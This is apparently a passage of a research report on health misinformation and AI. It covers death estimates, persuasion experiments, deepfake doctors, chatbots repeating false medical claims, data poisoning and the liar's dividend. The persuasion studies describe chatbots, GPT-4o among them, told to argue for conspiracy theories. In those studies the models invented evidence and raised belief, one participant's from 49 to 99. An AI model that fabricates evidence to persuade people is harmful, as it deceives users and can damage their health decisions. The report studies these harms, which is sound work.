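| Study | Place and period | Exposure | Causal assumption | Result |
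|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollenbacher and colleagues | United States, February to August 2021 | Antivaccine tweets, traced through retweets between counties | Hesitancy grew faster in more exposed counties because of the tweets | 14,000 refusals, 545 cases and 8 deaths (preprint: 750,000, 29,000 and 430) |
| DeVerna and colleagues | United States, one simulated wave, with Twitter data from January to September 2021 | Retweeting accounts that had shared low-credibility links | Enough exposure makes a person drop all precautions | Up to 14% more of the population infected; no estimate of deaths |
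| Council of Canadian Academies | Canada, March to November 2021 | Not measured; survey answers about the pandemic | Everyone who thought it a hoax or exaggerated would otherwise have been vaccinated on time | 2.3 million refusals or delays, 198,000 cases and 2,800 deaths |

The Canadian estimate of deaths is 350 times the published American one, although Canada has about a ninth of the population. Most of the gap comes from the number of vaccine refusals, which is 2.3 million in the Canadian model and 14,000 in the American calculation, a factor of about 160. The remaining factor of about two comes from the death rate among people who went without a vaccine, which is about 122 per 100,000 in the Canadian model and 57 in the American calculation. The longer Canadian period, which includes the autumn of 2021, could account for much of that difference.

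The two studies agree fairly well on how dangerous it was to go unvaccinated in 2021, but they disagree about how many people misinformation stopped from getting vaccinated. This is partly because they differ in scope. Bollenbacher and colleagues looked only at Twitter, which most Americans did not use, so their estimate misses people who were misled in other ways. The Canadian study looked at beliefs, such as the idea of a hoax, that people could have picked up from Facebook, podcasts or relatives. Facebook alone might account for far more deaths than Twitter. If unflagged posts there prevented 3 million vaccinations, as Allen, Watts and Rand estimated, the American rate would give about 1,600 deaths. The rest of the disagreement comes from the causal assumption, because a study of beliefs includes people whose decisions misinformation never changed.

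None of these estimates is reliable enough to use as the true toll. If the model is otherwise right, eight deaths is too low even for Twitter, because the formula counts only one day's loss. The Canadian figure is better read as an upper limit for people who held that particular belief. The deaths per 100,000 unvaccinated people are the most reusable result, because they do not depend on why people refused vaccination.

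### Deaths that vaccines could have prevented

Larger estimates also circulate, but they measure different things. In an imaginary town, COVID-19 kills 70 unvaccinated people, including 65 whom a vaccine would have saved. Those 65 deaths are vaccine-preventable. Some of these people could not get time off work, some were afraid of needles, and 25 had told a survey that the pandemic was exaggerated. Perhaps 5 would have been vaccinated if they had never come across a false claim. The Canadian method would count the 25 deaths, although misinformation caused only about 5.

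The Canadian panel also ran a scenario in which everyone in the country was vaccinated as soon as they were eligible. The result includes the effect of delays that misinformation didn't cause, such as missed appointments, so using it as an estimate of the harm from misinformation would overstate that harm.

Another kind of study estimates how many cases and deaths vaccination prevented. *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US* (Yamana, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) estimated that vaccines were associated with over 8 million fewer confirmed cases in their first six months. Gupta and colleagues, whom Bollenbacher and colleagues cite, estimated that vaccination prevented up to 140,000 deaths in the United States. These totals could help to estimate the harm from each missed dose, but not how many doses were missed or why.

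## Whether AI persuades people of falsehoods better than human writers do

The estimates of cases and deaths all concern falsehoods from 2020 and 2021, nearly all of which people wrote. If AI-made falsehoods persuade better, the same number of views would now do more harm. Estimating the difference requires the ratio of how far an AI-made falsehood shifts the average reader to how far a human-made one does.

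### Short posts and articles

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) reports an early comparison on health topics, conducted in October and November 2022. The researchers used GPT-3, a text generator from 2020, to write true and false tweets on 11 subjects. Eight were medical, including vaccines and autism, and homeopathy as a cancer treatment. They also collected real tweets on the same subjects, and for each subject kept five true and five false tweets from each source, or 220 in all. They recruited 697 English speakers through Facebook advertisements, showed each of them one tweet per subject, and asked whether it was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it.

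Participants accepted 11% of GPT-3's false tweets as accurate and 8% of those by people. They also accepted 84% of GPT-3's true tweets but only 72% of those by people, perhaps because GPT-3 wrote more clearly. They were therefore better at telling true tweets from false ones when GPT-3 was the source. The gap between the shares of true and false tweets they accepted was 73 points for GPT-3 and 64 points for people. They could not tell who had written what, and identified only 37% of the GPT-3 tweets as AI-written.

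The experiment was a quiz, and participants knew they would get a score at the end, so they were looking for falsehoods as few people do on their phones. It also measured whether participants thought a tweet was accurate, not whether it changed their minds. A reader who already thought that vaccines cause autism would have marked a tweet saying so as accurate whether a person or an AI had written it.

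*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* comes closer to measuring persuasion. In that study, 24.4% of people who read no article agreed with the main claim of a propaganda article, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 version. The original therefore raised agreement by 23.0 points and the GPT-3 version by 19.1, or 83% as much. However, propaganda is not necessarily false, and these articles were much longer than a tweet.

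*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes experiments by Kreps and colleagues in which readers found AI-written news at least as credible as human-written news. Some health studies don't allow this comparison because they include no human writing. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), for example, participants judged conversations about exercise and mental health, some of which contained invented science about muscles releasing "stress toxins". GPT-4 wrote both the accurate and the false conversations to keep the style the same.

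### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Unlike a tweet, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. They then randomly assigned people to discuss either that theory or an unrelated subject with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed the model to argue against the theory and gave it each person's reasons for believing it. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

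Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory than among those who discussed something else (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. Belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 fell by about 12 points. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment after 10 days and two months, the effect had not measurably faded.

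These figures are from the original paper, which has since needed correcting. In 2026, *Science* published a warning about it, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. According to Phelan, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The corrected data, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted that September, cover 2,044 people rather than 2,190. The average fall is still about 20% of the starting belief and still lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, reproduced the result with his students in two separate experiments.

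Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the reduction in conspiracy beliefs doesn't seem to depend on that. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that it also occurred when people thought they were talking to a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots reduce belief in health conspiracy theories despite people seeing them as AI. If so, a chatbot that hid that it was an AI might persuade slightly better, whether or not its claims were true.

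### Talking people into one

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults to test whether AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

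The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The median conversation took about five minutes. In the second experiment, GPT-4o with its safeguards in place complied just as readily and had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. In one conversation, about aircraft spraying chemicals to control people's behaviour, the model made up evidence and the participant's confidence rose from 49 to 99.

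Very large changes were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

For ethical reasons, the researchers immediately told participants that the AI might have lied to them, then had GPT-4o rebut the false claims one by one in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant whose belief about the chemicals had reached 99 ended at 10.

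This shows that correction can work, but people misled by a chatbot at home will rarely have the same conditions. The second model had a full transcript of the first conversation, including the instruction to mislead, and nobody had to look for the correction. Because everyone received it immediately, the experiments also cannot show how long the false belief would otherwise have lasted.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whether it was promoting the theory or arguing against it. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when promoting the theory, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against it. The increase was small partly because GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it.

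The fourth experiment used four leading models of the time with their normal safeguards.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Average change in belief | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of these conversations, regardless of its instructions. The developers of the other three models could presumably have trained them to do the same, so the harm a chatbot can do depends partly on how its developer trains it.

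The participants in this last experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with both Claude and Grok, and both rises could have been due to chance. People seem more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe, which would slow the spread of a falsehood from people a chatbot had convinced.

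### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. It compared people's opinions after a persuasive conversation with those of a control group.

Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9,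 the same as one version of GPT-4o. People who want to mislead others may therefore not need the most advanced systems.

Personal tailoring, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The researchers gave models a person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also the person's age, gender and party. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic personal information about the other person. The findings are compatible, because GPT-4 might have won mostly on the quality of its arguments.

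Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, and the most effective was telling the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to supply facts and evidence, the more persuasive version of GPT-4o made over 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

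Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The drop in accuracy is probably a side effect of the number of claims, since a model that has to produce 25 arguments for one position will run out of good ones. There is also no sign in the table of conspiracy results that lying helps by itself. Claude raised belief the most of the three models that complied, even though its share of false claims was about half Gemini's.

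Similarly, in Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the model raised belief by 10.7 points when it argued for the theory, even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. It did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death did. A filter that removed false statements would miss this kind of persuasion.

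Liao and Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was badly wrong (described in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

### A range for the ratio

Two direct comparisons of AI and human writing are available. GPT-3's propaganda was 0.83 times as persuasive as the human-written original. Its false health tweets fooled readers about 1.4 times as often as human ones, but the difference was only three percentage points (11% against 8%). For written text, a reasonable range for the ratio of AI to human persuasiveness is 0.8 to 1.4, and this evidence doesn't justify a central value far from 1.

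Both comparisons used GPT-3. Later models write much better, but it isn't clear that this makes a short text more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also showed some participants a 200-word message instead of a conversation. Their figures imply that the message moved opinion by about 7 points whether GPT-4o or the much larger GPT-4.5 wrote it. These results come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a short message has a limited effect however good the writer.

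Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the written message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Multiplying these gains by the range for written text suggests a chatbot would be about 1.2 to 2.1 times as persuasive as a human-written post. This assumes false health claims gain as much from conversation as political arguments do, which none of these studies tested.

The conspiracy experiments had no human persuader, so they cannot show how AI compares with human writers, and their effects look larger than they are. The 13.6-point rise in belief equals 1.19 standard deviations, roughly five times the average effect of health misinformation in the trials that Schmid and Bauer combined. But Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, so participants' ratings varied unusually little, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. If it were 30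 points, as it might be in the general public, the same rise would be about 0.45 standard deviations, close to the 0.41 that Schmid and Bauer found for longer pieces of misinformation. People who are unsure are probably also easier to persuade than people who have made up their minds.

How long the effects last is also uncertain. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month, whereas the effect of debunking conspiracy theories had not faded after two months. If false beliefs fade as quickly as the political opinions did, a rise of 13.6 points would shrink to about 5 points within a month.

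### People who can scroll past

Participants in all the conversation experiments had agreed to talk to an AI, and most took part for the money. Hackenburg and colleagues paid a fixed fee that people had earned after two turns, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. People evidently found the conversations interesting once they had started, but this is weak evidence of how many would start one without being paid.

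Suppose that a false post lowers each reader's willingness to have a vaccine by 1.5 points, and that a chatbot making the same case lowers it by 12. If 1,000 people see the post, the total loss is 1,500 points. If 1,000 people see a link to the chatbot and 10 of them open it and finish the conversation, the loss is 120 points. The chatbot would do more harm than the post only if more than one in eight of the people who saw the link finished the conversation. Advertisements and links rarely draw that large a share, although people who already consult a chatbot about their health would not need a link to reach it.

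The ratio for written posts should change less outside the laboratory, because inattention weakens human and AI posts alike. GPT-3 may even have had a small advantage, since readers took about 20 seconds to judge one of its false tweets and 23 seconds to judge one written by a person. If AI text is easier to take in, more people might finish it before scrolling on.

Choosing which human falsehoods to compare with AI's is a harder problem. Spitale and colleagues chose theirs at random, but most false posts reach almost nobody, and the few that reach millions are probably much more persuasive than average. An AI that is more persuasive than a typical tweet might do far worse against those. But someone using AI could also produce hundreds of versions of a claim, post them all and keep the one that readers respond to. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar by choosing among 12 or more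 replies at each turn, which made their open models 2.3 points more persuasive.

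## Deepfake doctors and false chatbot answers

However persuasive AI makes a falsehood, it can harm only people who come across it. People now encounter AI-made health falsehoods mainly in social media videos and chatbot answers. Fact-checkers can roughly count the videos' views, but chatbot answers are private, so evidence of their errors comes from laboratory tests and a few patients whose cases reached doctors or journalists.

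### A children's doctor on the menopause

On 11 August 2025, a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a specialist in children's public health at the University of Liverpool, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. He had no account there. Somebody had used AI to change what he said in footage of a talk he gave at a Public Health England conference. *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes the altered footage. The fake professor talked about "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause in which women stick a leg out of bed to cool down, then recommended a probiotic with ten plant extracts from the American supplement company Wellness Nest.

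The university reported the videos, and TikTok replied that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children reported them again. A couple of days later TikTok agreed that the videos broke its guidelines, but it left them online and only stopped recommending them. It banned the account after Full Fact emailed the company on 24 September, more than six weeks after the professor first learned of the videos. By then the "thermometer leg" video had more than 365,000 views, 7,691 likes and 459 comments. TikTok blamed a moderation error for the delay.

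Some viewers believed the video. One commented that it was "exactly what I'm going through", and the wife of one of the professor's friends nearly fell for it. But nobody has shown that anyone bought the probiotic because of it, or was worse off for taking it. Wellness Nest pays people who bring it customers, but it told Full Fact that these accounts had no connection with the company. It did not answer when asked whether their links had led to sales. A woman who buys a useless probiotic loses some money, but the harm could be much greater if she took it in place of a treatment that works. No one followed the viewers to find out whether any of them did.

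The same account had posted eight videos of a fake Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England. Full Fact also found a blog that explained how to use deepfakes to earn money from Wellness Nest products and linked to guides on choosing people to impersonate and evading the platforms' detection systems. EMARKETER's *AI doctor deepfakes are surging on social media* describes a case from the New York Times in which a scammer made the endocrinologist Robert Lustig appear to endorse a liquid weight-loss drug that no regulator had approved. A fake like that could injure people more directly, because buyers can't know whether the drug is safe.

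### Doctors who do not exist

*Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026) sets out to classify the various forms that fake doctors take. To judge harm, it helps to separate copies of real doctors from doctors invented by AI. Only the copies are deepfakes in the strict sense. A doctor who has been copied has a reason to complain and colleagues who may recognise him, yet the Liverpool videos stayed up for weeks. When the doctor is invented, nobody has a personal reason to report the video.

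Baydili and colleagues point out that a copied face or voice lends a false claim the standing of a real clinician. An invented doctor has only a white coat and a consulting room, but that seems to be enough to attract an audience. For *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026), the fact-checking group Science Feedback searched TikTok for "doctor advice", followed the platform's suggestions of similar accounts, and found 18 accounts with AI doctors in a few hours. Some copied real surgeons, and others showed men in scrubs whom nobody could identify. Most had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos from one account drew more than 14 million views.

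They claimed, among other things, that turmeric lowers high blood sugar and that cacao and beetroot unclog arteries. Some evidence suggests that a compound in turmeric helps with blood sugar, but a diabetic who took turmeric instead of medicine could become seriously ill.

Most of these accounts sold nothing, but their owners can still make money. In some countries, TikTok pays creators who have at least 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in the past 30 days and videos longer than a minute. Owners can also sell accounts with large followings. They can therefore make money from attention whether or not anyone believes the advice, and may not care whether it is true.

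*From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, has the largest count of such accounts. It found 232 Facebook accounts in English and Spanish that publish AI-made health advice, with a combined 81.5 million followers. About 36% post videos of AI characters posing as doctors. All 29 Spanish-language accounts that presented themselves as doctors had published misinformation about illness, and 12 of them had published it about cancer. Many direct their followers to a book or supplement for sale.

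The 81.5 million figure is a poor measure of exposure, because one person may follow ten of these accounts and see posts from none of them. A video in which "Dr Alejandro Gómez" claimed that four fruits starve cancer cells had a little over 19,000 views. Many viewers commented "NATURAL" to receive an ebook, so at least some were interested enough to act.

Fact-checkers collect examples because they are striking, so a collection cannot show how dangerous a typical item is. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items on all subjects from January 2025 to March 2026, which people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times. Full Fact judged that 46 had a substantive potential to cause specific harm and that the other 66 had little or none. These are judgements of what could happen, and Full Fact did not trace anyone who was harmed.

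### The AI-made share of health misinformation

A random sample gives a better idea of how much AI-generated misinformation people see. The best one comes from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), which covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. The researchers gathered about 3.3 million posts that contained at least one of roughly 100 search terms per language about health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics.

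They then drew 500 posts per platform and country at random, weighting each post by its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. The results therefore describe what people watch, and the many AI videos that almost nobody watches hardly affect them. Professional fact-checkers decided which posts were false or misleading and which of those contained AI-generated images or video.

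| Platform | Misinformation as a share of sampled posts | Share of that misinformation with AI images or video |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% |

Health was the largest subject, making up 57% of the AI-made misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. On TikTok, 24% of all misinformation was AI-made, so AI-made health items were about 14% of the total (24% × 57%). Health items of every kind were about half of the total, so a little over a quarter (14% ÷ 50%) of the health misinformation that people watched on TikTok in these countries had AI images or video in it.

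The 25% in the first row needs more caution than the 24% beside it. Half of the search terms were neutral words such as "Covid-19". The other half often or mostly appear in misleading posts, and the fact-checkers kept them only if the first 20 results included widely seen misinformation. The 25% is therefore the false share of what these searches bring up, not of all TikTok posts. The AI share depends less on the choice of terms because it is calculated only among false posts.

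The fact-checkers identified AI by eye. They did not try to detect AI-written text, and they presumably missed the most convincing fake videos, so the true share could be higher. But they also counted a post as AI-made if it contained an AI image. Someone who has written for ten years that lemon water detoxifies the body would add to the 24% by illustrating the same claim with an AI picture.

The most common health message in the whole sample, AI-made or not, was that diet and folk remedies can treat major diseases, followed by the claims that conventional medicine is unnecessary or harmful and that vaccines are unsafe. If the AI-made items follow the same pattern, more of them promote remedies than claim vaccines are unsafe. The harms to look for would then include abandoned or delayed treatment as well as missed vaccinations. Abandoned or delayed treatment is harder to count because no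 register lists the people who gave up a medicine because of a video.

A much higher figure comes from Hallam's *1 in 5 top TikTok videos in life-impacting industries are now AI-generated*, a British marketing agency's study of the top results for 25 search terms. The study found AI content in 40% of the most viewed health videos, and in 84% of those that came up for "health tips", according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. EMARKETER's *TikTok’s AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users* reports that TikTok said the findings do not accurately reflect its platform.

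Hallam counted AI-generated or AI-assisted videos whether or not they were false, and a true video with an AI narrator does no harm. The results also describe people who search for health advice, while most people on TikTok watch what the platform recommends. Given the 84% figure, people who search for "health tips" might still have good reason to be cautious.

### Whether more supply means more exposure

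Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. On volume, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Falsehoods were abundant before AI, and the minority who want them could already find more than they had time to read, so most of what AI adds will go unread.

They also doubted that AI would greatly improve the quality or targeting of misinformation. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises their argument that higher quality can conflict with a producer's other aims, such as seeming authentic. They argued too that targeting depends on infrastructure that generative AI does little to change, and that most people ignore targeted messages anyway. The point about targeting has held up well, since Hackenburg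 and colleagues later found that personal details added almost nothing to a chatbot's persuasive effect.

The European figures allow a rough test of the argument about volume. If demand sets the limit, AI-made falsehoods should replace human-made ones and leave the total about the same. The total was broadly stable between spring and October 2025 on Facebook, X and Instagram, where AI-made items were fairly rare. It rose on the two platforms with the highest AI shares, from about 20% to 25% of sampled posts on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube.

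On TikTok, AI-made items account for 6 of the 25 percentage points. Without them the total would be 19%, close to the earlier figure, as we would expect if AI had added to the old falsehoods without replacing them. On YouTube, AI-made items account for only 2.3 of the 12.3 points, so they can't explain the whole rise. The researchers did not measure the AI share in the spring, when AI doctors were already selling supplements, and a rise over two measurements could have other causes. These figures are slight evidence against the demand argument, and they cover only video.

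The argument also seems to depend on what people are looking for. People who read anti-vaccine websites want to read that vaccines are dangerous, and they had plenty of choice before AI, but someone who searches TikTok for "doctor advice" wants advice from a doctor. Few real doctors would recommend fruit for cancer on camera, so false advice that appeared to come from a doctor used to be scarce, even though other false advice was common. AI has made it plentiful, so people looking for a doctor's advice now get misinformation they never wanted.

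Attention is still limited, so time spent watching an AI doctor replaces time spent on something else. The false advice can do harm in any case, but viewers also lose good advice if they would otherwise have watched a real doctor. None of the figures show whether AI doctors more often replace real doctors' videos or entertainment. Simon and Altay have since applied their argument to elections in *Generative AI and elections*. It may be stronger there, because voters generally have firmer opinions about politicians than about health remedies.

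### How chatbots handle false medical claims

Nearly as many Americans now turn to chatbots for health information as to social media. In a June poll by KFF, an American health policy research organisation, 29% of adults said they did so at least monthly with chatbots and 31% with social media (*Three in Ten Adults Turn to Social Media or AI*, 2026). That 29% is nearly 80 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. In an earlier KFF poll, cited in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 65% of those who used AI for health advice named quick information as a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately.

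Eyal Klang, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested how often language models accept false medical claims. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes the study, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The test material was real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation inserted into each, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical cases written by doctors. The team put more than a million questions and instructions about this material to 20 open and commercial models.

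Overall, the models accepted the false information about 32% of the time. They accepted it almost 47% of the time when it was in a hospital note, but only 9% when it came from Reddit. They were also more likely to accept it when the question sounded authoritative, for example when the person asking claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the advice. According to Klang, this is because the models respond more to how a claim is written than to whether it is correct.

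The 32% is not the rate at which chatbots give people false health information, because the researchers gave the model a falsehood every time and most people's questions do not contain one. The average also depends on how much of each kind of material they used, so the separate figures are more informative. The 47% applies to a patient who pastes in a discharge note that contains a mistake, which is probably uncommon. The 9% is closer to the case of someone who has seen a claim online and asks a chatbot about it. If that rate held for claims from AI doctors, people who checked those claims with a chatbot would usually not be misled again.

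OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible to the false claims, while other models accepted up to 63.6% of them. All 20 models were available before February 2026, so the test is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. Some developers had already reduced the problem much more than others, which suggests that current models from the leading companies probably do better than the 32% average. But people also use older and cheaper models, including in health apps whose makers do not disclose the model.

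The main public health question is whether chatbots leave people worse informed than they would have been without them. Reuters mentions a study in *Nature Medicine* in which asking AI about symptoms was no better than an ordinary internet search at helping patients make decisions. An average result like that can include a few dangerous answers among many useful ones. DeVerna and colleagues also cite research showing that chatbots' health answers are substantially less accurate and less consistent in other languages than in English. The people who get the worse answers may have no affordable doctor to ask instead.

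### An invented disease and a real poisoning

A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood that the user never mentioned. In April 2026 *Nature* reported that scientists had invented a disease and that AI had then presented it to people as real. DeVerna and colleagues cite this report in connection with data poisoning, which means publishing false claims where a model will absorb them in training. Models that search the web while answering face a similar risk because they may not identify unreliable pages.

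An invented disease is an unusually hard test for a chatbot because the only sources are false, and nobody has written a page explaining that the disease does not exist. A lie about the measles vaccine would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages. The trick would work better for a seller who invented both a condition and a supplement to treat it. The report shows that a chatbot can repeat false claims about an invented disease, but it does not estimate how many people have looked up a made-up disease without knowing it was made up.

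The best documented injury is a bromide poisoning that three doctors described in a medical journal in 2025 and that DeVerna and colleagues retell. A 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, then replaced the salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations caused by the bromide.

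His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, once he was well enough to explain what he had done. They could not retrieve the conversation and concluded that they would never know exactly what the chatbot had told him. It may have recommended bromide as a food, which would be a dangerous error, or it may have listed bromide as a substitute for chloride in some other use, in which case the answer was true and the man misapplied it. He was already trying to cut out chloride altogether, which no doctor would have advised, and a web search might also have led him to bromide. The case predates the current models, which may well handle the same question better.

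DeVerna and colleagues also mention a lawsuit, which the New York Times reported in July 2026, claiming that ChatGPT led to a man's near-fatal health crisis. This is one side's account, but the lawsuit may produce better evidence than the bromide case because a court can order a company to hand over a conversation.

### Harm that leaves no record

Only a handful of cases are known among some 80 million monthly chatbot users in one country. DeVerna and colleagues argue that the number is low because nothing records the harm, though it could also mean that chatbots rarely hurt anyone. By contrast, a doctor's bad advice is recorded in the patient's chart. When a drug injures people, their doctors can file reports, and regulators may notice a pattern that no single doctor could see. A misleading advertisement is public, so a regulator can act on it.

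Only the user and the company can see a conversation with a commercial chatbot, and the companies give outside researchers no way to collect these conversations. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, even the developer cannot see what it writes. Users are unlikely to complain, because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. Someone wrongly reassured about a lump may never connect the chatbot's answer with a delayed diagnosis a year later. The researchers add that harm to vulnerable people is the least likely to be noticed, because they get less follow-up care. They propose that AI companies report harmful exchanges much as drug companies report side effects.

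The argument is more convincing for chatbots than for social media. DeVerna and colleagues extend it to AI-made posts because viewers may never learn that AI produced a claim and platforms have reduced researchers' access to data. Only LinkedIn gave Science Feedback the random sample it requested from all six platforms, but Science Feedback could still estimate how much AI-made misinformation people watched, and Full Fact could count the views of the Liverpool videos. Researchers know a fair amount about exposure to the videos but almost nothing about what viewers did next.

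Even chatbots often leave a record, because many users can reopen their old conversations, and a doctor who asked could read them. But doctors seldom know to ask, since most of the AI users in the cancer survey that Baydili and colleagues describe had not told their doctors about their AI use.

Missing records are also no evidence that the harm is large, because without them a low count of cases fits with almost any true total. To show that online falsehoods have caused illness, DeVerna and colleagues rely partly on Bollenbacher and colleagues' study of antivaccine tweets and on their own worst-case simulation. Neither is a firm basis for an estimate, and both concern falsehoods written by people.

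Harm from a chatbot's advice would be easier to miss when the resulting illness is common. Bromide poisoning is rare today, so the man's case was unusual enough for his doctors to publish it. But suppose another man has chest pain, accepts a chatbot's suggestion that it is indigestion, and dies of a heart attack that night. His death would look like thousands of others, and nobody would have a reason to connect it to the chatbot unless somebody read the conversation on his phone.

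## The liar's dividend and distrust of true information

AI-made media can also harm people who never see any of it, as in the invented case of Tomas, who mistook a genuine video about his tap water for a fake. The liar's dividend depends on the same kind of doubt. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named it in a 2019 article on deepfakes.

Public figures were calling genuine evidence fake before deepfakes became common. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, give two examples from 2017. Spain's foreign minister responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake ones, and an American mayor called recordings of his insulting remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

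Such a claim can help the person who makes it even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about evidence at the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who says that somebody cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order. The claim may help him even if the judges reject it, perhaps because the prosecution first has to spend time proving that the video is genuine. In public health, the delay itself could cause harm. If the water company in Tomas's city called the recording of its engineers a fake, and experts took four days to authenticate it, people might drink the water for four more days.

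### How believable a denial is

A denial is more believable when people think fakes are more common, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Suppose a viewer thinks that a fraction f of damaging recordings are fake. Everyone in a fake recording denies it, and so does a fraction d of the people in genuine ones, while the rest admit what they did. When somebody denies a recording, the viewer should put the chance that it really is fake at

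f / (f + d(1 − f))

If a viewer thinks that 2% of incriminating recordings are fake, that everyone shown in a fake denies it, and that half of the guilty also deny, the chance that a denied recording is fake is about 4%. If she thinks that 30% are fake, the chance is 46%. The guilty person behaves the same way in both cases, and nobody has to fabricate anything. News stories that make fakes seem common would be enough to raise her estimate, even if they exaggerated.

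The formula also suggests that a denial becomes less convincing as more guilty people use the excuse instead of confessing. If they all use it, d rises to 1 and the chance in the second case falls from 46% to 30%.

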